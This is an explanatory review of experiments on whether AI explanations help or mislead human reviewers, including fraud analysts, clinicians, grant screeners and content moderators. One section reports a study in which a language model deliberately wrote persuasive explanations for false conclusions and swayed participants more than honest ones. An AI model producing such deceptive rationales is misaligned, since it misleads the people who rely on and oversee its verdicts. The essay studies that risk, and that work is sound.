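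When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart (95% interval 1.2 to 20.7) and 6.5 times as high with a written explanation (2.0 to 21.7). Highlighting made no significant difference. Effects that large are inconsistent with the strict version of the view, but the estimates are very imprecise. Spillner and colleagues tested the charts and written explanations in a second round, using a different prediction model, so the change of model may account for part of the difference.

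Participants switched in 48% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 34% of those where it was wrong. Written explanations did little to help people without experience of AI tell these cases apart. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

The view also predicts that a bad reason will not reduce a verdict's influence. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 300 members of the American public. Participants rated ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), read advice from a simulated AI fact-checker that was wrong half the time, and rated the statements again. One group saw only a verdict that the statement was likely true or likely false. A second group also read an implausible explanation, which was vague, supported a different conclusion or was clearly off topic, such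 as one about cats for a statement about humans. A third group saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the verdict when it came without an explanation, 60% when it came with an implausible explanation and 69% when it came with a plausible one. Of the people given implausible explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice, yet the group moved towards the verdict about as often as people given no explanation.

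Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that getting any advice from the AI mattered more than how good the explanation was. That is a fair description of how many people changed their ratings, but less so of how much they changed them. On four of the ten statements, a plausible explanation roughly doubled the average change in the rating. On three statements that most people had judged correctly, wrong advice left the majority wrong when it came with a plausible explanation, but not when it was a bare verdict.

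The experiment had no group that rated the statements twice without advice, so some of the change in ratings may have come from being asked again. Unlike moderators or fraud analysts, participants also had no case evidence to inspect, so those who didn't know whether a health claim was true and couldn't look it up had little besides the verdict to rely on.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

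Fraud analysts do have case evidence, and two experiments with the same three professionals reached different conclusions about them. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021), and Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a more realistic version (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Both used payments from an online retailer whose system automatically approves low-risk payments, declines high-risk ones and leaves the uncertain ones to analysts.

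In each experiment the analysts worked first with the payment details alone, then with the system's risk score as well, which was the nearest thing to a verdict, and finally with explanations of the score. Each explanation listed the six factors that contributed most to the score, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. Three common methods, LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP, produced the lists. The second experiment added two controls, one with random factors and one with irrelevant factors, such as the seconds in the time of the payment.

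| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost to errors, 2022 | Average time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
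| Details, score and random factors | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Details, score and irrelevant factors | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In 2021 the analysts' accuracy fell by 11 points when they saw the score, and explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of that loss. This is only weak evidence against the view, because none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. With 200 payments in the score condition and 300 for each kind of explanation, differences of up to about nine points fall within the margin of error.

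In 2022 the explanations did not significantly improve any measure of performance over the score alone. TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 14 seconds a payment and SHAP by 16, which supports the claim that reasons take time. The analysts rated the quality of their information much lower with the two controls, which showed random and irrelevant factors, but performed about as well as they did with the real explanations. They felt surer of their decisions with the real explanations but did not pass fewer payments to a senior colleague.

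Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, including the mix of payments. Jesus and colleagues had given the analysts equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, whereas only about 15% of payments in the real queue are fraudulent. Analysts who expect fraud to be rare may do badly when it makes up half of their cases. But the 2021 result remains when the analysts' 2021 error rates are applied to a queue with 15% fraud. Accuracy would be about 77% with the details, 72% with the score and 78% to 81% with explanations. So if the mix mattered, it changed how the analysts behaved.

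The second experiment also replaced accuracy as the main measure. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which beats every condition in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated the revenue that errors cost. With the weights they chose, the formula comes to:

share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

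A legitimate payment counts as four times its value because the retailer gains the sale and can expect three times as much in later purchases. Blocking it loses the sale about half the time and the later purchases about one time in ten, so the cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the payment. Blocking a legitimate $100 order therefore costs $80, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. This measure suits the job better, but accuracy in 2022 was also about the same with and without explanations, so the choice of measure isn't why their benefit disappeared.

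Analysts could now also escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Once they had the score, they escalated only 1% to 3% of payments, too few to explain much.

The biggest difference between the experiments is that accuracy fell when analysts saw the score in 2021 but rose when they saw it in 2022. The second experiment therefore had no loss for explanations to recover. Chance may explain the difference, because the fall in 2021 was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). The second experiment used 500 payments in every condition and deserves more weight. Practice may also explain the difference, since the analysts had already taken part in the first experiment.

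Practice also complicates the comparison within each experiment. There were only three analysts, and they all went through the stages in the same order. Their recovery in 2021 may have come partly from getting used to the score. In 2022 they saw SHAP's explanations first and the random and irrelevant factors last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by then the analysts may have become better at ignoring explanations.

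### When the verdict is wrong

Neither fraud experiment shows how often analysts caught a misleading score. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this more directly by showing clinicians predictions from a model deliberately biased to make systematic errors. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

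According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023), clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model's predictions and explanations than with no AI. With the biased model's predictions, they were 11.3 points less accurate than with no AI. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher when the biased predictions came with explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant, and Jabbour and colleagues still found lower accuracy than with no AI.

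This supports the view more strongly than an unchanged acceptance rate would, because the explanations were meant to serve a specific purpose and largely failed to. Similarly, in an earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. The pooled analysis by Berger and colleagues also supports the view.

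None of this shows that the clinicians ignored the explanations. A doctor who studies an explanation but fails to recognise the bias in it reaches the same wrong diagnosis as one who never looks at it. Making the explanation more prominent might help the doctor who skips it, but the doctor who misses the bias needs an explanation that makes the error easier to see.

### Other ways to get a null result

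A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. In the nurse-scheduling study, the number of suggestions each participant accepted typically differed from the average by about one and a half. With only 16 participants, the researchers may well have missed an average change of half a suggestion, or about 8% of the six on offer. The sepsis study had more participants, but the dose shifts also varied widely, with standard deviations of 83 ml an hour for advice alone and 60 ml an hour with an explanation.

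The 2022 fraud experiment has the same problem, though less obviously. Each condition contained 500 payments but only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the three real kinds of explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, but a real fall of around ten points would matter a great deal to the retailer. The analysts also declined fewer payments with most of the explanations, and this change was significant. They declined fewer even when the listed factors were random or irrelevant, so the content of the lists was probably not the cause. The change suggests that something about the explanation stage, or its place at the end of the experiment, made the analysts more willing to approve payments.

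The nurse-scheduling study counted good and bad suggestions together, which can also hide an improvement in judgement. Averaging over participants can hide the effect of a reason that some find convincing and others find suspicious.

Weak explanations are a second possible cause. In the 2021 fraud experiment, one factor appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, so analysts could learn little from it about a particular payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter drew on a wider range of factors, but their explanations of the same score shared only about half of their factors on average. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for different information, such as how the listed factors compared with their organisation's past decisions. Calabrese and colleagues likewise found that moderators at Snapchat often ignored generic explanations. These results count against particular kinds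 of reason, and more specific reasons might work better.

Reasons may also have added little because the advice alone was enough. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommended dose alone could have changed most doctors' prescriptions as much as they were willing to change them. The neurosurgeons were right 87.7% of the time with the prediction, which left little room for a heat map to improve their accuracy.

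Finally, the reason may only repeat what the reviewer can already see, and then even an ideal reviewer would give it no weight. The doctors could see all of the patient's data, including the five features in the explanation. The shift planners could see how many nurses were on each shift when they read "reduction of overstaffing". Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model picks up the same signals as the analysts do, so its score mostly saves them time and its explanations give them more to read. In the health experiment, by contrast, people had only their own knowledge to rely on, and a plausible explanation swayed more of them than the verdict alone did.

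## The view that reasons persuade, whether or not the verdict is right

A reason is useful if it sways reviewers mainly towards right verdicts. Some researchers think written reasons often don't, because people take fluency and coherence as signs of truth. In their view, a well-written reason makes people readier to accept a verdict whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a system flags the post "immigrants can register at the town hall" as hateful. A moderator who saw only the verdict would probably override it immediately. But suppose she also sees the system's explanation, which is that the post singles out immigrants as people to be registered, and that regimes have drawn up such lists before persecuting minorities. Because this argument is coherent, she may start to doubt her correct judgment that the notice is harmless.

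A language model can write an argument like this for almost any verdict. If its arguments are equally well written whether the verdict is right or wrong, the quality of the writing should not influence the moderator. If it does, her threshold for accepting a verdict falls.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to language models for advice, connects this to the illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they understand how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues found that users who read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

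### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

The most complete test outside a laboratory was at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds start-ups working on social problems. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the first screening round of its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They drew 48 proposals at random from 531 submissions, and 228 people made 3,002 decisions about which should go through. Of these screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, and the other 156 were students.

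Screeners apply five criteria in order and reject a proposal that fails any of them. The proposal must be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the challenge, rely on technology, and be good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time. MIT Solve's regular screeners told the researchers that the first and last criteria are matters of opinion and the middle three are matters of fact.

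The language model GPT-4 assessed every proposal against each criterion, writing out step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, then a percentage chance that the proposal met the criterion. Lane and colleagues treated anything below 75% as a fail because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions. The AI passed 20 of the 48. The researchers describe the cut-off as somewhat arbitrary, and the same model would have rejected fewer proposals with a lower one.

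Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI advice, the AI's pass or fail verdict on each criterion, or those verdicts with a rationale for each. The full application was always available. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal, and screeners took about the same time in all three conditions. A rationale was around 200 words long and took most of a minute to read, so anyone who read one carefully had less time for the application.

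The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's. The first column gives the rate when they had not seen its advice, which is how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

| AI's recommendation | No AI shown | Verdict alone | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
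| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The verdict raised overall agreement by 19 points and the rationale added only two more, which fits the view that reviewers mainly follow verdicts. But on subjective rejections, the rationale raised agreement by about 12 points (p = 0.006). On objective rejections, the difference between 82% and 79% could easily be due to chance, and on recommendations to pass there was no difference.

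One explanation is that screeners could check the objective criteria themselves. They can easily check the application to see whether a proposal lacks a prototype, so a rationale adds little, but they have no similar way to check a claim that the proposal isn't good enough, and a screener who is unsure has little to weigh against a confident argument. Agreement also had the most room to rise on the subjective rejections, because screeners without AI had agreed with only a quarter of them. The agreement rates imply that there were only about 17 such proposals, so the 12-point figure could differ in another batch.

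Agreement may also have risen because rationales pointed to real weaknesses, such as a budget that doesn't match the plan, that a screener with two and a half minutes would miss. If rationales mostly did this, they should have improved the selection. But according to external judges' ratings, screeners who saw only the verdict chose better proposals than those who saw the rationale, and better than those without AI. This makes it harder to attribute the extra agreement to screeners learning from the rationales.

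Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks for everyone except the MIT Solve staff. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective criteria and gave its rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. Compared with the pattern without AI, about 2.7 times as many clicks was associated with a 33% increase in the odds of passing the proposal. The trend was in the same direction when screeners saw only the verdict, but it was not statistically significant.

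Screeners were more likely to accept a subjective rejection when they clicked more, but only if they saw the verdict without a rationale. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only "fail" searched the application to find out what was wrong with it, while those who also saw a rationale had an answer and stopped looking. This is plausible, but the researchers did not control how much anyone clicked. Disagreement may instead cause the clicking, if screeners who already disagree with the AI click around to find support for their view.

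### What later versions add

The team has published several versions of the study, and the figures can seem to conflict. In an earlier conference version, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues stressed the effect of rationales on subjective judgements at all levels of expertise. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* reports that screeners were 9 points more likely to reject a proposal with AI than without it. The rise was 6.5 points when the AI gave only a verdict and 11.5 when it added a rationale. These figures measure how likely screeners were to reject a proposal, while the 12-point rise was in agreement on subjective rejections.

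Lane and Boussioux (2025) report in a working-paper abstract that agreement was 19 percentage points higher for screeners with AI, close to the rise from 54% to 73% or 75% in the table. The later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), gives the figure as "19%". A 19% relative increase would raise agreement from 54% to only about 64%, so the figure must be in percentage points.

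Press coverage in August and September 2026 described a newer version. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post from the technology company Okoone, gives as its headline figure that evaluators accepted the AI's recommendations 67% of the time. This matches the average across all three conditions in the earlier version, so it seems to include people who saw no recommendations. Okoone also calls all 228 screeners experienced, although more than two-thirds were students.

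The more important differences concern decision quality. In the 2025 conference version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newest version the verdict alone improved decisions but the verdict with a rationale did not. In all three accounts, verdicts helped and adding rationales did not help further. The accounts differ on whether people who read rationales still did better than people with no AI. This may be due to a change in how decisions were scored, since the newest version compares them with the views of four experts.

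In the newest version, screeners with rationales let through fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but turned down more that the experts would have advanced. They followed more recommendations to reject, both right and wrong, as the persuasion view predicts. Wright adds that rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly goes against a mistaken recommendation.

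The view does not predict that persuasion works in only one direction. According to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which reposts a Computerworld report, screeners also went along with the AI when it approved weak proposals. But in the earlier figures, they accepted 88% of approvals with or without a rationale. The researchers attribute the asymmetry partly to negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A simpler possibility is that screeners were already inclined to pass most proposals, so they learned something new only from arguments for rejection.

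In the 2025 conference version, Lane and colleagues report that screeners agreed with the AI more when its rationale was more persuasive and its assessments were consistent across criteria. They conclude that screeners used coherence as a shortcut, but they did not vary coherence independently of the proposal. One obvious flaw in a proposal may make a persuasive rejection easier to write and also make the proposal easier to reject without the AI's help.

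### Wrong recommendations for antidepressants

In an experiment on prescribing, researchers had more control because they decided which recommendations would be wrong. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician made 17 choices, five without advice and 12 with a drug recommended on screen. One in three of these recommendations was wrong, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

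The recommendation came alone or with one of three explanations. A feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's medical history that supposedly contributed to the prediction. A heuristic explanation gave relevant rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The placebo explanation stated only that recommendations were based on patients' standard diagnosis codes (ICD-9). The simulated system presented every recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable "the AI" was.

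Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated each option for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The table gives the clinicians' average scores. They averaged 0.357 when they chose without advice.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

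The lowest score, 0.262, came from wrong recommendations with feature-based explanations, and it was significantly lower than the score without advice. The score was 0.298 when the same recommendations came without an explanation. Each of these two estimates has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the difference between them could easily be chance, and it doesn't show that the explanations made the wrong recommendations more convincing.

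Jacobs and colleagues show that wrong recommendations harmed decisions overall and that no explanation reliably prevented the harm. Their results for correct recommendations don't support the persuasion view either. If explanations made clinicians more willing to accept advice in general, scores should have risen when the advice was correct, but 0.397 and 0.390 are almost the same as 0.394.

Clinicians also followed little of the advice. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves "extremely familiar". An explanation may do little to persuade people who have already decided to ignore the system. The scores also measure persuasion only indirectly, because a clinician can reject the recommended drug and choose another poor one.

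### Longer and more persuasive explanations

The antidepressant explanations were short lists and rules. Language models write continuous prose, which may be more persuasive. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) asked 124 people to classify American news articles as left, centre or right. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation, and then answered again.

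The odds that participants changed their answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. For example, if 8% of answers changed after a brief explanation, about 21% would change after a detailed one. Participants also became more confident after seeing the AI's response, whether or not its label matched the one assigned to the article's publisher.

The publisher's label is a weak standard of truth. A left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral report on a flood, and a reader who moves from "left" to "centre" after reading a good explanation may be correcting an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that classifying political bias is subjective and treat the publisher's label as a reference point. Their results therefore show that the explanations influenced readers, but not how much of that influence was harmful. A detailed explanation also makes more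 points than a brief one, so its effect may come from those extra points as well as from its length.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Kozuch Dhooghe (2026) varied persuasiveness more directly. In a large experiment, they gave people AI predictions with narrative explanations written to be more or less persuasive. None of the versions meaningfully improved accuracy over the prediction alone, but the narratives seemed to make people rely on the AI more, even when its prediction was wrong.

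If people ignored the narratives, we would expect accuracy to stay the same. But it could also stay the same if the narratives persuaded people to accept similar numbers of additional right and wrong verdicts, so the evidence on reliance matters more here.

### Explanations written to deceive

In most of these experiments, the system produced wrong verdicts by accident or the researchers inserted them, and the explanations were not designed to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues deliberately had a language model argue for false conclusions. In an online experiment, 1,192 participants judged whether statements such as news headlines were true, with help from an AI that classified the statements honestly or deceptively. The AI gave its classification either alone or with an explanation.

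Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than wrong classifications alone did. The antidepressant study, with far less data, could not settle whether explanations had this added effect. Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people.

Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, though this need not mean that lies are inherently more convincing. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation can strengthen that belief only a little, while a deceptive one can weaken it a lot.

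Participants still found explanations less credible when the reasoning did not support the AI's classification. They had more trouble with arguments that were valid but started from a false claim. To detect a false claim, a reader usually needs outside knowledge or time to look it up. A moderator who reads that a phrase is "a known extremist slogan" faces the same difficulty if she has never heard the phrase.

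Knowledge of the subject may help people resist persuasive explanations. DHInsights, a health-technology outlet, describes a study in which language models explained skin diagnoses with plausible readings of ambiguous features. These explanations were more convincing to lay people than to trained clinicians. At MIT Solve, however, rationales influenced experts and students to a similar degree.

### Reasons with nothing in them

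If coherence persuades people, the mere form of a reason may too. The idea goes back to an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). A researcher approached people about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or a placebic one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a copier.

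When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to the bare request, 94% agreed when given a real reason and 93% when given a placebic one. Popular accounts usually report only these figures. When the favour was large, because the researcher had more pages to copy than the other person, 24% agreed to the bare request, 42% when given a real reason and 24% when given a placebic one. The placebic reason no longer had any effect. People apparently accepted the word "because" as a reason when little was at stake, but considered the reason itself when agreeing would take more of their time.

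The copier experiment measured willingness to do a stranger a favour, which depends on politeness as much as on belief, and a fraud analyst has no reason to be polite to her software. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea with prototype software that recommended food. Thirty people received recommendations with no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to those of real ones, but this small study did not establish whether people would have accepted a bad recommendation.

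Studies of decisions give mixed results. In the antidepressant study, the placebo explanation made no detectable difference to clinicians' scores, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. The placebo did contain some information, though, because clinicians could learn from it that the system used diagnosis codes and so might have missed other parts of the patient's history. Implausible explanations also made little difference in Sergeeva and colleagues' health experiment, but Lai and Tan's random highlights did raise acceptance.

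The difference may lie in whether people can tell that a reason is empty. Anyone can see that a comment about cats does not bear on a claim about humans. Ten words highlighted in a hotel review look like the output of an analysis, and readers can't easily tell that a computer picked them at random. So the form of a reason may be enough to persuade people when they can't tell that it is empty. This is an inference from studies with different tasks and participants, and a direct test would have to compare obvious and hidden placebos on the same cases.

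### Feeling convinced and changing a decision

Claims that reasons persuade people often rest on questionnaires, which record whether people found an explanation helpful or trusted the system more. People can report such feelings without deciding any differently, as the fraud analysts and nurse managers did in the earlier experiments.

Advice can also change decisions without much change in confidence. In the antidepressant study, clinicians did worse with wrong recommendations but were about as confident as without advice (3.62 and 3.67 on a five-point scale). They rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52), so they had some sense that the advice was worse, but it still harmed their choices. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either rating.

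Higher confidence could do damage later even if it doesn't change the current decision. A reviewer who handles one case after another may stop asking colleagues for a second opinion or spend less time on the next flag. Wang and colleagues measured confidence after each article but did not study these later effects.

### Presence, length and truth

The persuasion view combines two claims that need different tests. The first is that adding a reason leads people to accept more verdicts, including wrong ones. The newest account of the MIT Solve experiment supports this claim for rejections, and the experiment on deceptive explanations supports it for false classifications. The antidepressant study and the diagnostic experiment by Jabbour and colleagues do not support it.

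The kind of reason given may explain much of this split. The studies that found persuasion used written arguments, while the antidepressant study used short lists and rules, and the fraud experiments described earlier used ranked factors. A written argument supplies a conclusion and explains why each factor matters, which readers of a list must work out for themselves. But the tasks also differed. People judging proposals and headlines often have little firm evidence of their own, while a psychiatrist choosing a drug can draw on years of training. No experiment described here gave the same reviewers both lists and arguments for the same cases.

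The evidence is thinner for the second claim, that the truth of the reason makes little or no difference. MIT Solve's screeners saw whatever rationales GPT-4 wrote, and the researchers did not replace sound ones with unsound ones. The news-labelling study varied how much the explanation contained, and Marusich and Kozuch Dhooghe varied how persuasive it was. None of these studies can show whether people would have responded less to a false reason that read equally well.

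Researchers who varied the content of the reasons found that it had some effect. In the deception experiment, people found illogical explanations less credible than valid ones. The health experiment and Lai and Tan's comparison of real and random highlights had similar results. People therefore react to the content of a reason, at least when its faults are visible in the text.

But a reviewer can read closely enough to reject nonsense and still accept a false reason that makes sense. Plausible explanations misled people in the health experiment, and Danry and colleagues' deceptive explanations worked because they sounded right. To reject such reasons, a reviewer would have to compare them with the case evidence, and the MIT Solve screeners had two and a half minutes to do so.

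## The view that reviewers use reasons to check the verdict

Comparing a reason with the case can be quick if the reason is specific. Suppose a pharmacist gets an alert about a prescription for ibuprofen. If the stated reason is only "high risk of harm", she has to go through the patient's whole record to check it. If the reason is that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the alert links to the entry in the medication list, she can look at that entry. If the patient still takes warfarin, she accepts the verdict, because she knows the two drugs together can cause bleeding. If the entry ended in January, she has good grounds to override the alert.

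On this view, a reason helps when it points reviewers to something they can verify faster than they could review the case from scratch. Such reasons should help reviewers tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones. If the view is right, many reasons will make no difference, because checking them takes as long as judging the case.

### Solving a problem and checking an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) develops the argument with a maze. A system has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its path, the person can trace it. An unbroken path proves the answer right, so the person needs to solve only the mazes where the path runs through a wall.

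Fok and Weld think that a useful explanation works much like what computer scientists call a certificate, a solution that can be checked quickly even if finding it may take a very long time. An example is a colouring of the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding one by trying out combinations can take impractically long, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

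A checkable reason could make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that labels images correctly 10% of the time and a person, Avery, who labels 80% correctly. Avery can always tell from the explanation whether the system is right, accepts its right answers and labels the other images unaided:

combined accuracy = a + p(1 − a)

Here, a is the system's accuracy and p is the person's. Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 82%, and someone who is right half the time when working alone reaches 55%. The formula assumes that the system is equally accurate on images the person would get right and images the person would get wrong. If the system succeeds only on images that Avery finds easy, Avery stays at 80%.

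A highlighted passage can be enough to check one verdict but not another. If a system says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, a person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If a system classifies a film review as positive, it can highlight the critic's praise for the special effects, but the critic may conclude further down that the film was terrible, so a person still has to read the whole review, as they would have without the explanation. Moderators face both situations. When a system flags a post for publishing someone's home address, highlighting the address is nearly enough to confirm the flag. When the flag is for harassment, a highlighted insult is not enough, because the two people may be friends who are joking.

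Fok and Weld give two reasons why highlighted words and lists of factors rarely expose errors. A system can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so the reviewer sees nothing amiss. It can also reach a right verdict for a bad reason, and a reviewer who notices this may override the verdict. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to judge the case from scratch and saves no time. The maze has a similar problem, since a suggested path that goes through a wall doesn't rule out another path that works.

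If this argument is right, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A reviewer can use the sentence about Ulm to check the verdict even if the system got its answer from somewhere else. A list of every weight in a large model is faithful, but nobody could check a verdict with it. For some verdicts no reason is enough to check them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

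To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's hotel reviews and the first experiment with fraud analysts, by whether they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. In the five where they judged that it did, people with AI explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three, people using the AI did better than both even without explanations.

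The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies had reported their results, so knowing which explanations worked may have influenced which ones they judged verifiable. In a stronger test, researchers would predict the effect of making explanations easier or harder to check before running the experiment.

### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They start from the idea that people choose how to work with an AI by weighing effort against benefit. Accepting the verdict takes no effort but lets errors through, while solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer takes effort but catches some of them. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier, which the explanations in many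 earlier experiments didn't do. For example, when people have to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's argument may take as much effort as reading the passage.

The researchers ran five experiments in which a total of 731 online participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

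In the first experiment, the drawn path reduced over-reliance when the mazes were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference when they were 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. This fits the theory, because people can solve a small maze almost as fast as they can trace a path through it, while solving a large one takes a long search.

The second experiment made the same information harder to use by giving participants a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") instead of a drawn path. On both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the drawn path, and about as many as people with no explanation. This is the best evidence that the effort of checking matters, since the two explanations described the same route. One weakness is that the researchers recruited the list group later and compared it with people from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly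 assigned to the two explanations.

In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion. So people do use a reason when the error in it is obvious. Real systems can't mark their mistakes this way, because a system that could detect a mistake could correct it instead.

In the fourth experiment, 114 participants worked on large mazes, earning 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. The drawn path again reduced over-reliance, and its estimated effect was more than twice that of paying 50 times as much (2.47 against 0.93 in the researchers' statistical models). The higher reward may have led people to check the path more carefully or to solve more of the mazes themselves, but the experiment doesn't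 separate the two.

Seventy-six people chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for working without an explanation and earning fewer for working with one. They gave up more credits when the explanation saved them more work: about 17 more for a drawn path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a list of directions.

Mazes, however, suit the theory unusually well. Each maze has one right exit, anyone can recognise a wall, and every wrong suggestion in these experiments came with a visible fault. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are rarely this good.

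### Tagged posts at Snapchat

Professional moderators know the rules by heart and judge most posts in seconds, so a stated reason can't save them much work. To measure how much it does save, Calabrese and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a generic description of the policy rule and 800 with tags on the offending words. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and rotated the sets of posts among them.

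| Compared with the post alone | Change in time per post | Moderators significantly faster | Moderators significantly slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rule | +0.02 s (not significant) | 20% | 28% |
| Tagged words | −1.34 s | 36% | 12% |

Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of that time. At that rate, a moderator who reviews 1,000 posts a day would finish about 22 minutes earlier. The generic screen also showed which rule the post had allegedly broken, so the saving can't come from the verdict alone. Afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had consistently taken the tags into account, but only 8% said this of the generic rule.

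Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on the posts with wrong explanations. The result on those posts is weak evidence against over-reliance, because the posts did break the rules and a moderator who accepted the verdict without looking at the tags would also have been right. The one-tenth of posts that broke no rule are a better test, with about 2,000 decisions on each screen. Accuracy did not change significantly there either, so the moderators apparently did not save time by accepting more flags blindly. But they also didn't catch significantly more wrong flags, which the checking view predicts they would.

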